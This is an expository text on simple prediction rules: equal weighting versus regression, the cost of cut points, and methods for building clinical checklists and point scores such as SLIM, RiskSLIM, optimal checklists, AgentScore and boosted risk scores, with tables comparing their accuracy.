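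Wainer gave a proof that, for k uncorrelated predictors with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing every weight with 0.5 would lose less than k/96 of the outcome's variance. The correct average loss is k/48, because Wainer left a factor of two out of an integral. With three predictors, the loss is 6.3% of the variance, not 3.1%. Wainer also wrote that the loss would be smaller with correlated predictors, but if the true weights vary independently of one another, the average loss is k/48 whatever the correlations.

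The range of weights is a larger problem. Four uncorrelated predictors with weights drawn from that range would explain 108% of the variance on average, which is impossible, so the theorem cannot describe a checklist of ordinary length. Wainer correctly said that any range of the same width would give the same loss, but with true weights between 0 and 0.5 that loss is a quarter of the variance the predictors could explain, compared with 8% in the original range. Equal weights still do fairly well in that case, as their predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.87 with those from the ideal weights, but the choice of weights does matter.

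### Why fitted weights can lose on new data

In practice, researchers don't know the true weights, so they estimate them from a sample, usually by *regression*, which finds the weights that fit the sample best. On that sample, the fitted weights always fit at least as well as equal weights, because regression could have chosen equal weights. But some of the fit comes from chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in new cases. These patterns do not affect equal weights, which do not depend on the sample.

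Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, gathered the best-known evidence with Bernard Corrigan in 1974. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) brought the results to a wider audience. An "improper" model is one whose weights are not chosen to best fit the data. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes.

| What people or models predicted | Human judges, average | Random weights, average | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
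|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 graduate students, 10 measures | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teachers, 111 graduate students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses, 3 features | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

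Dawes and Corrigan also tested random weights, fixing only the direction of each predictor and drawing the sizes at random 10,000 times for each data set. Even these models matched or beat the judges. In the two student samples, the correlation between regression's predictions and the outcomes fell from 0.69 to 0.57 and from 0.54 to 0.38 on new cases, where equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it, and quoted a line from the 1974 article: "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at".

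The evidence that equal weights beat regression is weaker than the fame of these results suggests. Dawes lists the grades twice because judges at two universities predicted them, but both rows concern the same 90 students, and the gap of 0.03 there could be due to chance. The judges' figure of 0.19 comes from an admissions committee whose ratings Dawes could compare for only 23 of the 111 students. In the one large sample, regression clearly outperformed equal weights. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski and colleagues made similar comparisons on a larger collection of data sets.

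A rough calculation gives the sample size above which fitted weights predict better than equal weights. Fitting k weights, instead of using equal weights and fitting only the overall scale, adds an error of about (k − 1)(1 − R²)/n on new cases, where n is the sample size and R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the ideal weights would explain. Equal weights add an error of R²(1 − r²) whatever the sample size, where r is the correlation between the equal-weight and ideal sums. If the ideal weights are 1, 2 and 3 and R² is 0.25, the two errors are equal at about 42 cases when the predictors are uncorrelated, and at about 150 when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. If R² is 0.10, the figures are about 126 and 450. Equal weights therefore look best when the outcome is hard to predict, the predictors overlap and the sample is small. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs at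 least 15 or 20 cases per predictor.

Critics argued that such conditions are rare. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, generated artificial samples from known weights, fitted models to them and tested the models on fresh samples. Equal weights predicted best only when every true weight was positive, the weights were not far apart and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. Later simulations produced conflicting results. Jason Dana and Dawes concluded in 2004 that social scientists should nearly always weight predictors equally or by their separate correlations with the outcome. *Simpler Isn't Better* repeats part of that study and finds that ordinary regression usually does better once the settings are restricted to values plausible in social science.

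The dispute is largely about which true weights and sample sizes are typical. *Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares* (Davis-Stober, 2011) shows how to calculate, for a given sample size and level of predictability, the proportion of all possible true weights that would favour a fixed set, such as equal weights, over ordinary least squares. A researcher would still not know the true weights in a particular hospital or court.

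Researchers can also use methods that fall between equal weighting and ordinary regression. In Newman's simulations, ridge regression, which pulls unstable weights towards zero, always did better than ordinary regression. Laughlin, in *A bayesian alternative to least squares and equal weighting coefficients in regression*, assumes that the weights are roughly equal and then adjusts them to fit the data. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) treats the similar problem of averaging several forecasts. Because estimated weights alone are unstable, it mixes them with equal weights in a proportion that depends on the data. These methods weaken the case for equal weights as a remedy for small samples, but the weights they produce are usually too awkward to add up mentally.

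### Where the argument fails

Counting a criterion in the wrong direction does far more damage than giving it the wrong weight. In the example with uncorrelated predictors and true weights of 1, 2 and 3, reversing the weakest predictor reduces the plain sum's correlation with the ideal from 0.93 to 0.62. Reversing the strongest reduces it to zero, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. Regression also often gets signs wrong when predictors overlap and the sample is small, as Newman's simulations showed. Doctors usually know that low blood pressure is a bad sign in pneumonia, but they may be less sure whether a high level of a new blood marker is good or bad.

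The argument also fails when one predictor dominates. If the true weights are 10, 1 and 1 and the predictors are uncorrelated, the plain sum correlates 0.69 with the ideal weighted sum, while the dominant predictor alone correlates 0.99. The same problem arises in voting. An expert who is right 90% of the time should outvote five people who are each right 60% of the time, but not six. A majority vote between the expert and two of the weaker voters is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. Dawes reports a case of this kind in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

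Negative correlations between the predictors do similar harm, as a police decision in Denver shows. The city wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker but cause less serious injury. Officials could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman weighted stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders equally. They found a bullet that beat the existing one on both stopping power and injury, and the city adopted it. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights. McClelland cites the same study as a warning, because stopping power and safety had a correlation of −0.98 across the bullets. People choosing among options have usually discarded those that are worse in every respect, and among the rest, an option that is better in one way tends to be worse in another. If two qualities have a correlation of −0.93 and their true weights are 0.75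 and 0.25, McClelland calculates that equal weights capture only about 12% of the variation in the options' true value. Dawes concedes that only eight of the bullets were worth considering and that any set of weights would have picked one of them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether equal weights picked the best of the eight.

This problem is worse when people choose between bullets, houses or bus routes than in diagnosis, where signs of the same disease tend to occur together. It can still arise in a hospital if doctors have already sent home the patients with no warning signs. Among those who remain, a patient without one sign is more likely to have another.

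Neither weighted scores nor counts can handle interactions, where the meaning of one criterion depends on another, as in the earlier rule that paired confusion with high urea. Dawes therefore restricts the argument to predictors that are *conditionally monotone*, meaning that a higher value predicts a higher outcome whatever the values of the other predictors.

Large samples remove the error in estimating weights, but not the loss from using equal weights when the true weights differ. A health service with a hundred thousand records has no statistical reason to assume equal weights when it can estimate them.

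The last failure arises in decisions about one person at a time. A correlation measures how well a score ranks people, and William Remus and a colleague objected in 1978 that it ignores the costs of misclassifying them. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, as when a university fills a fixed number of places with the best applicants. That answers the objection for admissions, but a doctor deciding whether one patient needs a hospital bed is not ranking anyone and needs a calibrated risk to weigh against those costs.

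Suppose the three criteria in the first example had odds ratios of 2, 6 and 18, and that a patient with none of them had odds of 1/108. A patient with only the strongest criterion would have a 14% risk, while a patient with the two weaker criteria would have a 10% risk despite the higher count. Patients with a count of one would have risks ranging from 1.8% to 14%. A table of death rates by score could therefore be correct on average for a group and still be wrong for nearly everyone in it.

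### What cut points cost

A checklist often loses less accuracy by weighting its items equally than by reducing each measurement to a yes or a no.

If a measurement has a normal distribution and a straight-line relationship with an outcome, scoring people 1 above the median and 0 below it keeps about 64% of the variance that the measurement explained. This is because the correlation between the measurement and its 1/0 version is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the square of that is about 0.64. A measurement that explained 25% of the variance in the outcome would explain about 16% after the split.

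Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the same loss (the article's summary gives 0.647, a slip for 0.637) and said it reduced a study's chance of detecting a real relationship about as much as discarding 38% of the cases would. The loss grows as the cut point moves away from the middle. A criterion that only the top 20% of people meet keeps 49% of the explained variance, and one that only the top 10% meet keeps 34%. Many clinical criteria apply only to a minority of people. The loss is smaller if risk jumps near the cut point, but for age or blood pressure a smooth rise is more plausible.

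Adding more criteria doesn't necessarily make up for the information lost by using cut points. For three uncorrelated predictors with true weights 1, 2 and 3, equal weights keep 86% of the variance that the ideal weighted sum explains. Also splitting each predictor at its median reduces that to 55%. If each pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.5, the figures rise to 96% and 73%, because a patient who just misses one cut point has probably passed another. In both cases, the cut points lose more of the variance than the equal weights do.

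Scoring each item on more than two levels recovers part of the loss. A normally distributed measurement scored as 0, 1 or 2 points, the scale used for each sign in the Apgar score, can keep up to 81% of the variance it explained before it was grouped.

The best-known criticism of cutting a measurement in two is *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression: a bad idea* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006). Using a trial of treatment for a liver disease, they argue that the practice weakens a study's ability to detect effects. It also causes *residual confounding*. If a study compares two treatments and adjusts only for whether patients are over 65, the patients in one group may still be much older than those in the other, and the effect of age can be mistaken for an effect of treatment.

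Royston and colleagues also warn against searching the data for the "optimal" cut point. A researcher who tries every possible age and keeps the one that best separates survivors from those who died is partly selecting for chance differences, so the chosen cut point will look better than it is. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that splitting at the median, or at another percentile fixed in advance, avoids this bias.

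*State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out that a single cut point also hides any relationship that is not one-directional. In an infection, for example, both very low and very high body temperatures can be dangerous, but if temperature is split at a middle value, it might appear to make no difference.

A checklist applies a cut point to every measurement before adding up the results. Supporters defend this on the grounds that the final decision, such as whether to give a patient a bed, is yes or no anyway, but that justifies only one cut point, applied to the total risk. A better defence concerns small samples. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a 2026 study of a coronary care unit, argues that when few patients have had the outcome, cut points chosen in advance on clinical grounds keep a model stable, because the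 exact shape of each relationship doesn't have to be estimated.

This is a good argument against fitting complicated curves to sparse data, but a weaker one against using the measurements themselves. A straight line needs only one fitted weight, the same as a yes/no criterion, and keeps far more information when the true relationship is roughly straight. Convenience is the stronger reason for cut points, since standardizing a patient's age and adding it to a standardized urea level takes a calculator or a computer.

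## Tests on stored data: simple rules against complex models

A researcher with records of past cases can compare a threshold-count rule with a complex model without treating anyone. The researcher splits the records, builds both on one part and checks their predictions on the other. Such tests are easy to run, so there are many of them, and the people who run them have often just developed one of the methods being compared.

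### Equal weights on small data sets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared simple rules with multiple regression on 20 data sets. *Model complexity*, a chapter of course notes, describes one of the outcomes, school dropout rates. Each method had to pick which of two schools, cities or animals had the higher value on the outcome, so a guess would be right half the time. The team turned the predictors into yes/no facts, splitting measurements at the median. They fitted each method on a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this many times.

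The equal-weights method counted the facts in favour of each option. *Take-the-best* checked the facts in order of reliability and chose the option favoured by the first one on which the two options differed, so it ignored most of the facts.

| Method | Facts used per choice, average | Correct on old cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
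| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression fit the training cases best but predicted new cases worst. Its accuracy fell nine percentage points between the two, against four for equal weights. The larger drop reflects the estimation error described earlier. Most of the data sets had fewer than 100 cases, and half of those were set aside for testing. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a regression with seven or eight predictors needs well over 100 cases to learn from. The median splits also discarded detail that regression could have used and a count could not. Equal weights can therefore compete with regression when data are scarce and already coarse, but a lead of one percentage point under those conditions is weak evidence that they are better.

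Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2017) ran a larger comparison in *Simple Regression Models*, with 60 data sets and stronger competing methods. Equal-weights regression routinely beat state-of-the-art regression methods, especially when the training sample was small. No simple model predicted well on every data set, but on nearly every one at least one simple model did. This finding is of limited use to someone building a rule, who has to know beforehand which simple model will suit the data, and the records needed to find out could also be used to fit weights. The study also provides little evidence about checklists, because equal-weights regression adds up full measurements, as Wainer recommended, while checklists lose much of their accuracy by using cut points.

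### Select, regress and round

A compromise between fitted and equal weights is to fit the weights and then simplify them, which is how many hospital scores were made. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) gives the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Its designers rounded the weights from a regression, giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, older age and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. The yearly risk of stroke rises from 1.9% at a score of 0 to 18.2% at a score of 6.

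In 2017 Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and colleagues at Stanford turned the habit into a recipe that anyone with basic statistics could follow.

1. *Select.* Start with no criteria. Add the one that most improves the model's fit, then the one that adds most to that, and stop at a number fixed in advance, such as five.
2. *Regress.* Fit a *logistic regression* to those criteria alone. This is the standard way to estimate the weights in the log-odds formula given earlier.
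3. *Round.* Choose the largest number of points any criterion may carry. Scale the weights so that the biggest one equals that number, and round the rest.

Suppose the regression gives weights of 1.8, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and a criterion can be worth at most three points. Scaling the weights so that the largest equals 3 gives 3, 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. These round to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the card omits the last criterion.

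The Stanford team's main example was bail. From more than 100,000 decisions by judges in a large American city, they built a score for the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. It uses only the defendant's age and the number of earlier missed dates. A defendant aged 18 to 20 gets 8 points and one over 50 gets none, and earlier missed dates add 0 to 10 points. The score did about as well as a *random forest*, a model that averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, which used all the available information about each defendant. The team estimated that judges who followed the score could have detained half as many people with no appreciable rise in missed court dates.

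That estimate depends on outcomes missing from the records. If a judge detained a man whom the score would have released, nobody knows whether he would have come back to court. The researchers inferred these outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This works if the judge saw nothing important that the file left out, such as a threat to flee. The researchers tested how much such hidden facts could change their results, but the size of the hidden effect remains an assumption.

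The team then tried the recipe in 22 domains. Rules with a handful of criteria predicted about as well as logistic regression with every available variable, though random forests usually did better than either. An ordinary regression therefore seems to keep most of its predictive power when a researcher cuts it to a few variables and rounds the weights. The recipe cannot capture effects that depend on combinations of criteria, because it does not test for them.

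### Searching for the best score: SLIM and RiskSLIM

Rounding each weight separately may not produce the best score with whole-number points. Two methods by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, both described in Chi and Birbil's *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), search for that score directly. SLIM, from 2016, looks for the whole-number weights that misclassify the fewest people, with a penalty for each criterion used, and gives only a yes-or-no answer. RiskSLIM, from 2019, looks for the weights that give the best predicted probabilities.

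Shiina and colleagues write out RiskSLIM's problem. Let yᵢ be +1 if person i is a case and −1 otherwise, and let sᵢ = w₀ + w₁xᵢ₁ + … + wₚxᵢₚ be that person's total, where w₀ is a starting value and p is the number of candidate criteria. RiskSLIM chooses the weights to

minimize (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × (number of criteria with non-zero weight)

where N is the number of people and every weight except w₀ must be a whole number between −M and M.

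The first term is the average *logistic loss*. Each person's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the score assigned to what actually happened. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The second term adds λ for each criterion, so a criterion gets onto the card only if it lowers the average loss by more than λ.

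The best-known score made with RiskSLIM is 2HELPS2B, from 2017, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures from a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It gives one point for each of five findings and two points for a sixth. Its AUC was 0.82 on the 5,427 recordings used to build it. Shiina and colleagues report that researchers have since applied the same family of methods to data on released prisoners and hospital deaths.

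### Optimal checklists

Zhang and colleagues restricted the SLIM problem to rules that only count how many criteria are met. Each candidate criterion is then either on the list or off it, which makes the search much easier, so they had the computer choose the cut points as well.

Let λⱼ be 1 if candidate criterion j goes on the list and 0 if it stays off, so that person i's count is cᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ. Let zᵢ be 1 if the checklist gets person i wrong. The program then has to

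minimize (missed cases) + W × (false alarms) + a tiny charge for each extra criterion and for a higher count threshold m

subject to

- B zᵢ ≥ m − cᵢ for every person who is a case
- B zᵢ ≥ cᵢ − m + 1 for every person who is not

where B is any sufficiently large number. The two constraints make the computer count mistakes truthfully. Say the threshold is three. For a case who meets two criteria, the right-hand side is 3 − 2 = 1, so zᵢ has to be 1 and the program records a missed case. For a case who meets four, it is −1, and zᵢ can stay at 0. A non-case who meets three gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, a false alarm. W is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss, the ratio F/M from earlier. The tiny charges matter only when two lists make equally many mistakes, and then the shorter one wins.

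Other requirements can be added to the program as extra lines. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most eight criteria and at most one cut point for each measurement. A hospital could also require that any list with an item about coughing include one about fever.

They tested the method on seven medical data sets, each balanced between cases and non-cases so that a coin toss would be wrong half the time. They built the rules on four-fifths of the records and measured errors on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. They compared the rules with other methods, including *XGBoost*, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Another was a checklist that took less computation to build. It was made by fitting a logistic regression and replacing each weight with 1, an approach similar to Burgess's.

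| Outcome to predict | Patients | Optimal checklist | Cheap checklist | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD diagnosis | 594 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 873 | 8.7% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 16.7% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Death from cardiogenic shock | 8,815 | 22.6% | 23.0% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Death in hospital | 21,139 | 29.2% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 28.0% |
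| Death in kidney failure | 1,722 | 33.8% | 37.9% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 9,766 | 33.9% | 34.2% | 33.0% | 36.6% |

(Errors on new patients.)

Logistic regression beat the optimal checklist on five of the seven data sets, by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points. XGBoost made 8.5 fewer mistakes per hundred patients than the checklist on kidney failure, but it did worse than the checklist on four other data sets. It may have done worse because it memorized its training cases. On cardiogenic shock, it got 6.4% of the training patients wrong but 26.3% of the new ones. Tighter limits on the trees would probably have helped. Both XGBoost and logistic regression received each measurement as yes/no criteria cut at four points, so the table doesn't show what they could have gained from the exact values.

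On some tasks, the choice of cut points mattered more than exact search. When Zhang and colleagues split every measurement at its median instead, the optimal checklist's error rose from 0.5% to 17.1% for ADHD and from 16.7% to 28.8% for heart disease. The optimal checklist beat the list built without exact search by more than four percentage points for hospital death and kidney failure. On the other five tasks the gap was 1.5 points or less, and for heart disease the list built without exact search had the lower error.

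The readmission checklist shows what comes out. It predicts that a patient will be back within 30 days if at least three of these six hold:

- at least one admission in the past year
- at least 14 days in a hospital bed
- a stay of at least 8 days
- chronic or uncontrolled pain
- mood problems in the past five years
- substance abuse in the past month

The rule is wrong about a third of the time, as is every other method in that row of the table. The second and third criteria seem to measure much the same thing, an overlap the Jones committee would not have allowed.

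The word "optimal" also needs qualifying. There are about 70 million billion ways to choose eight criteria from the 484 candidates in the hospital death data. The solver avoids trying them all by discarding whole groups of lists once it can prove that none of them beats the best list so far, and it reports how much improvement it has not yet ruled out. After an hour, it had proved its list the best possible only for ADHD. For hospital death, the best list had a training error of 29.6%, and the solver could rule out only lists with an error under about 6%, so a better list may or may not exist. Zhang and colleagues rightly present reporting this gap as an advantage, since a committee of experts that writes a poor checklist cannot tell whether the data or the committee is to blame.

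Their practical example was a shorter version of the standard questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder, which has 20 questions and can take more than ten minutes. The program found a version with eight questions and a threshold of four that gave the same result as the full questionnaire for 90.9% of new patients. The researchers had set a limit of 5% on the share of patients flagged by the full version that the short one could miss. It missed 4.7% of these patients in the training data and 6.3% among new patients. The full questionnaire's result also came from a counting rule, applied to the same 20 answers, so the study shows that one count can approximate another but not whether either identifies people who are ill.

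Fairness requirements carried over to new patients even less well. On the kidney data, the first checklist raised false alarms far more often for some groups than for others. Zhang and colleagues added constraints that held the difference between groups to 15 percentage points. Among new patients, the difference between Black women and White men fell from 54.5 points to 30.6, still twice the limit. These figures are rough because only about 340 new patients were divided among six groups, but the constraints guarantee the limit only for the records used to build the checklist.

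### AgentScore: criteria from a language model

SLIM, RiskSLIM and the optimal checklists all choose from criteria that somebody has already written. Doctors often think in terms that databases don't store as columns, such as a creatinine level that has doubled since admission. AgentScore, by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, uses a language model to write such criteria and ordinary statistics to evaluate them.

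The language model, GPT-5 in the main tests, is given the names of the measurements and summaries such as averages, but no patient records. It proposes criteria in a fixed format: a cut point, a range, a ratio, a change over time, or two conditions joined by "and" or "or". A program then tests each criterion on the data and keeps it only if it reaches an AUC of at least 0.60 by itself and does not pick out nearly the same cases as one already accepted. A second call to the model can reject criteria that make no medical sense, but cannot add new ones. Finally, the model assembles a list of at most six criteria and revises it up to ten times, using the accuracy the program reports. The program sets the count threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Building one list took between 20 minutes and a little over an hour and cost about $1.12 in fees.

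Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested it on eight tasks from two American collections of hospital records, with between about 8,000 and 546,000 patients each. The table gives AUCs for patients held back from the training data, ordered by how common the outcome was.

| Outcome to predict | Patients with the outcome | Logistic regression | Decision tree | AgentScore | Optimal checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
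| Death, heart failure patients | 5.0% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Death, atrial fibrillation patients | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Start of drugs to raise blood pressure | 10.7% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Acute kidney injury | 13.4% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Over 3 days in intensive care | 25.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Over 5 days in hospital, lung disease (COPD) | 42.0% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
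| Over 5 days in hospital, lung cancer | 44.6% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Over 7 days in hospital, pneumonia | 46.2% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

On average, AgentScore reached 0.71, against 0.73 for a small decision tree and 0.72 for logistic regression. That is a good result for a count of six unweighted criteria, since the other models used the full set of measurements. But the comparison did not include a boosted-tree model or neural network, so the study does not show how much performance a hospital would lose by choosing the count over the strongest model it could run. AgentScore also had more information about the patients, because it could use changes over time, while methods that could not handle a series of readings received only the last one.

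Zhang's optimal checklists appear to do worst, averaging 0.62. They beat AgentScore on all three tasks where more than 40% of patients had the outcome, but did much worse where few did. This may be because they were built to make the fewest mistakes, and when only 5% of patients die, a checklist that flags nobody is right 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had avoided this problem by balancing their data first, and the pattern suggests that nobody did so here. The pattern did not hold in a separate test, with a model trained in one hospital's intensive care unit and tested in another's, where 14% of patients died. The optimal checklist did slightly better than AgentScore in that test (0.76 against 0.74).

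The other competing methods were also at a disadvantage, because Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues restricted them to weights of −1, 0 and +1 to match AgentScore. Under this restriction, RiskSLIM averaged 0.66 and FasterRisk, a faster method of the same kind, averaged 0.68. This is a fair test of which method writes the best unweighted list, but it does not test whether a point score with weights up to five would have been more accurate.

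To test how much of the gain comes from the language model's criteria, the team gave those criteria to the other methods. FasterRisk improved only from 0.68 to 0.69, and the optimal-checklist solver from 0.62 to 0.65. Asking the model for a checklist outright, with no statistical checks, gave 0.59. A simple procedure that added criteria one at a time scored 0.53. This is strangely low, because every criterion in the pool had an AUC of at least 0.60 alone in the screening data, so a list with one criterion ought to have done better. On three of the eight tasks the procedure scored exactly 0.50 in every run, which is the value the researchers recorded when a method failed to produce a working score. Its low score looks more like the result of a broken baseline than evidence about adding criteria step by step.

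Accuracy rose smoothly with the number of criteria on all eight tasks. On many tasks, four or five criteria already did well, and each further one added less. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues show this only in a graph. They set the limit at six criteria because the scores doctors already use are about that long, with a median of five items in their survey.

The heart failure checklist has six criteria and a threshold of three:

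- bicarbonate divided by chloride is under 0.2
- white cell count is at least 10 and bicarbonate is at most 25
- urea nitrogen is at least 30
- creatinine is between 1.5 and 5.0
- the admission was urgent or an emergency
- white cell count is between 10 and 20

A patient with a white cell count of 15, bicarbonate of 18 and chloride of 100 gets three points from those results alone, which is enough to count as high risk. If the white cell count rises to 25, which is usually a worse sign, the patient loses a point and falls below the threshold. The check for overlap compares the patients with the outcome who meet each of two criteria. It allows criteria that share a measurement unless almost exactly the same patients meet both. The first criterion also requires a division, which does not fit well with the aim of a rule that needs no arithmetic, though a laboratory could print the ratio with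 the result.

Eighteen clinicians from six countries reviewed four pairs, each with a list from AgentScore and a score from FasterRisk. The researchers told them to assume both tools in each pair were equally accurate.

| Question | Chose AgentScore | Chose FasterRisk |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the way guidelines reason | 85% | 15% |
| Easier to apply under time pressure | 71% | 29% |
| Would prefer to put into use | 81% | 19% |

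Twelve clinicians preferred AgentScore overall, one preferred FasterRisk and five had no preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinicians rated their willingness to use a checklist with one point per item at 4.3, and a score that needs mental arithmetic at 3.9. They rated their trust in an AI-generated score at 2.7, or 4.4 if someone had validated it on 50,000 patients elsewhere.

The clinicians gave these opinions after looking at the scores on a page, without scoring any patients. The percentages come from 72 judgements by only 18 people, and only a third of them gave the same answer on ease of use in all four pairs. The clinicians also complained of weights such as +3 and +5 in the FasterRisk scores, but the version of FasterRisk in the accuracy tests could not use such weights. AgentScore therefore beat one version of FasterRisk on accuracy and another on convenience, and the study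 did not compare it with either version on both.

### Boosted scores and new targets

Three other papers from 2026 change how the computer builds the score or what it tries to maximize.

Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, use XGBoost's method but limit each tree to a single question. In each round the program finds the one cut point on one measurement that best corrects the remaining errors, and adds a small part of that correction to the score. After several hundred rounds it adds up the corrections made at each cut point, and the totals become the score's points. Because a measurement can have several cut points, the score can reflect a risk that rises steeply and then levels off, or one that is high at both ends of the measurement's range.

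An example score for heart failure gives 0.9 points for age 60 to 69 and 1.6 for 70 or over, 0.4 for men, up to 0.9 for weight, up to 0.4 for blood pressure and 1.1 for smokers. A heart that pumps out less than half its blood with each beat adds 1.9. A 65-year-old man who is somewhat overweight, has an upper blood pressure of 135, smokes and has a heart that pumps normally scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 1.1 = 3.0. The points are natural logarithms of relative risk, so at any given time his risk of being hospitalized with heart failure is about e³, or 20, times that of someone with a score of zero.

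Georgantas and Richiardi compared the method with a tuned XGBoost and with AutoScore, a 2020 program that cuts each variable into bands and assigns points to the bands. On four yes/no outcomes, the boosted score's AUC was between 0.003 and 0.025 lower than XGBoost's. Plain logistic regression also beat the boosted score on three of the four, by at most 0.013. The boosted score beat AutoScore on all four and used an average of 17 rules per score, compared with AutoScore's 41. Seventeen is still about three times the length of the checklists above. On these data sets XGBoost did only slightly better than logistic regression, but its lead was larger when the outcome was a quantity such as a house price or an insurance cost.

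Shiina and colleagues keep RiskSLIM's whole-number weights but try to maximize the AUC. The AUC is hard to maximize directly because it jumps whenever a case overtakes a non-case, so they minimize a penalty that a solver can handle. The penalty for each pair is zero if the case outscores the non-case by at least one point, one if they tie, and one more for each point by which the non-case leads. One minus the average penalty is a lower bound on the AUC, so reducing the penalty raises that bound. Among the eight invented patients in the first section, the penalty is zero for 12 of the 15 pairs, one for each of the two ties, and two for the pair in which the survivor led by a point. The average is 4/15, which gives a lower bound of 0.73, compared with a true AUC of 0.87. The method also limits the number of questions instead of the number of answer options, so a question about age counts once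 however many age bands it has. It often reached a higher AUC than regression with a penalty on the weights or with variables added step by step, and took a few minutes at most.

Chi and Birbil go after something closer to the purpose of a score. *Net benefit* counts the cases a rule catches and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how much they matter:

net benefit = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N × p/(1 − p)

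Here p is the risk at which the user thinks action becomes worthwhile, so p/(1 − p) is the same ratio F/M as before. Suppose the doctor treating the eight invented patients would act at a risk of 20%, which makes a false alarm a quarter as bad as a miss. Acting on everyone with a score of at least 2 catches three deaths and raises two false alarms, for a net benefit of 3/8 − 2/8 × 1/4 = 0.31. A threshold of 3 catches two deaths with one false alarm and gives 0.22, the same as admitting all eight patients. The stricter threshold has higher specificity, but at this level of concern it is no better than admitting everyone without using the score.

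Chi and Birbil's program finds the small whole-number weights that maximize net benefit over a range of values of p, with a penalty for each criterion. It uses a range because doctors or lenders may disagree about the right value. They also prove that whole-number weights can do as well on the training data as any linear score if the weights are allowed to be large enough, but a card with weights in the hundreds would be too hard to use by hand. On eight public data sets and a large set of loans, they report results that match or improve on SLIM, RiskSLIM, logistic regression and decision trees. As with AgentScore, the comparison did not include boosted trees. A score built this way accounts for the consequences of errors from the start, but its quality depends on choosing a suitable range of p.

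### Limits of comparisons on stored data

People who propose a method usually test it against others that they had less reason to tune. The optimal checklist was the best checklist in Zhang and colleagues' tests but came last of the named rivals in Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues'. AutoScore equalled logistic regression in the AgentScore study, then came last on three of four tasks when Georgantas and Richiardi ran it. This can happen without anyone cheating. *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024), which introduces another way to build checklists, re-ran Zhang's program with every measurement cut at its average. Choosing its own cut points was one of that program's main features, and the earlier study had already shown that fixed ones could hurt it badly. Methods that lose to their rivals in their inventors' own tests are also seldom published. Georgantas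 and Richiardi did better by tuning XGBoost while leaving their own method's settings fixed, and their method came second to XGBoost on most tasks.

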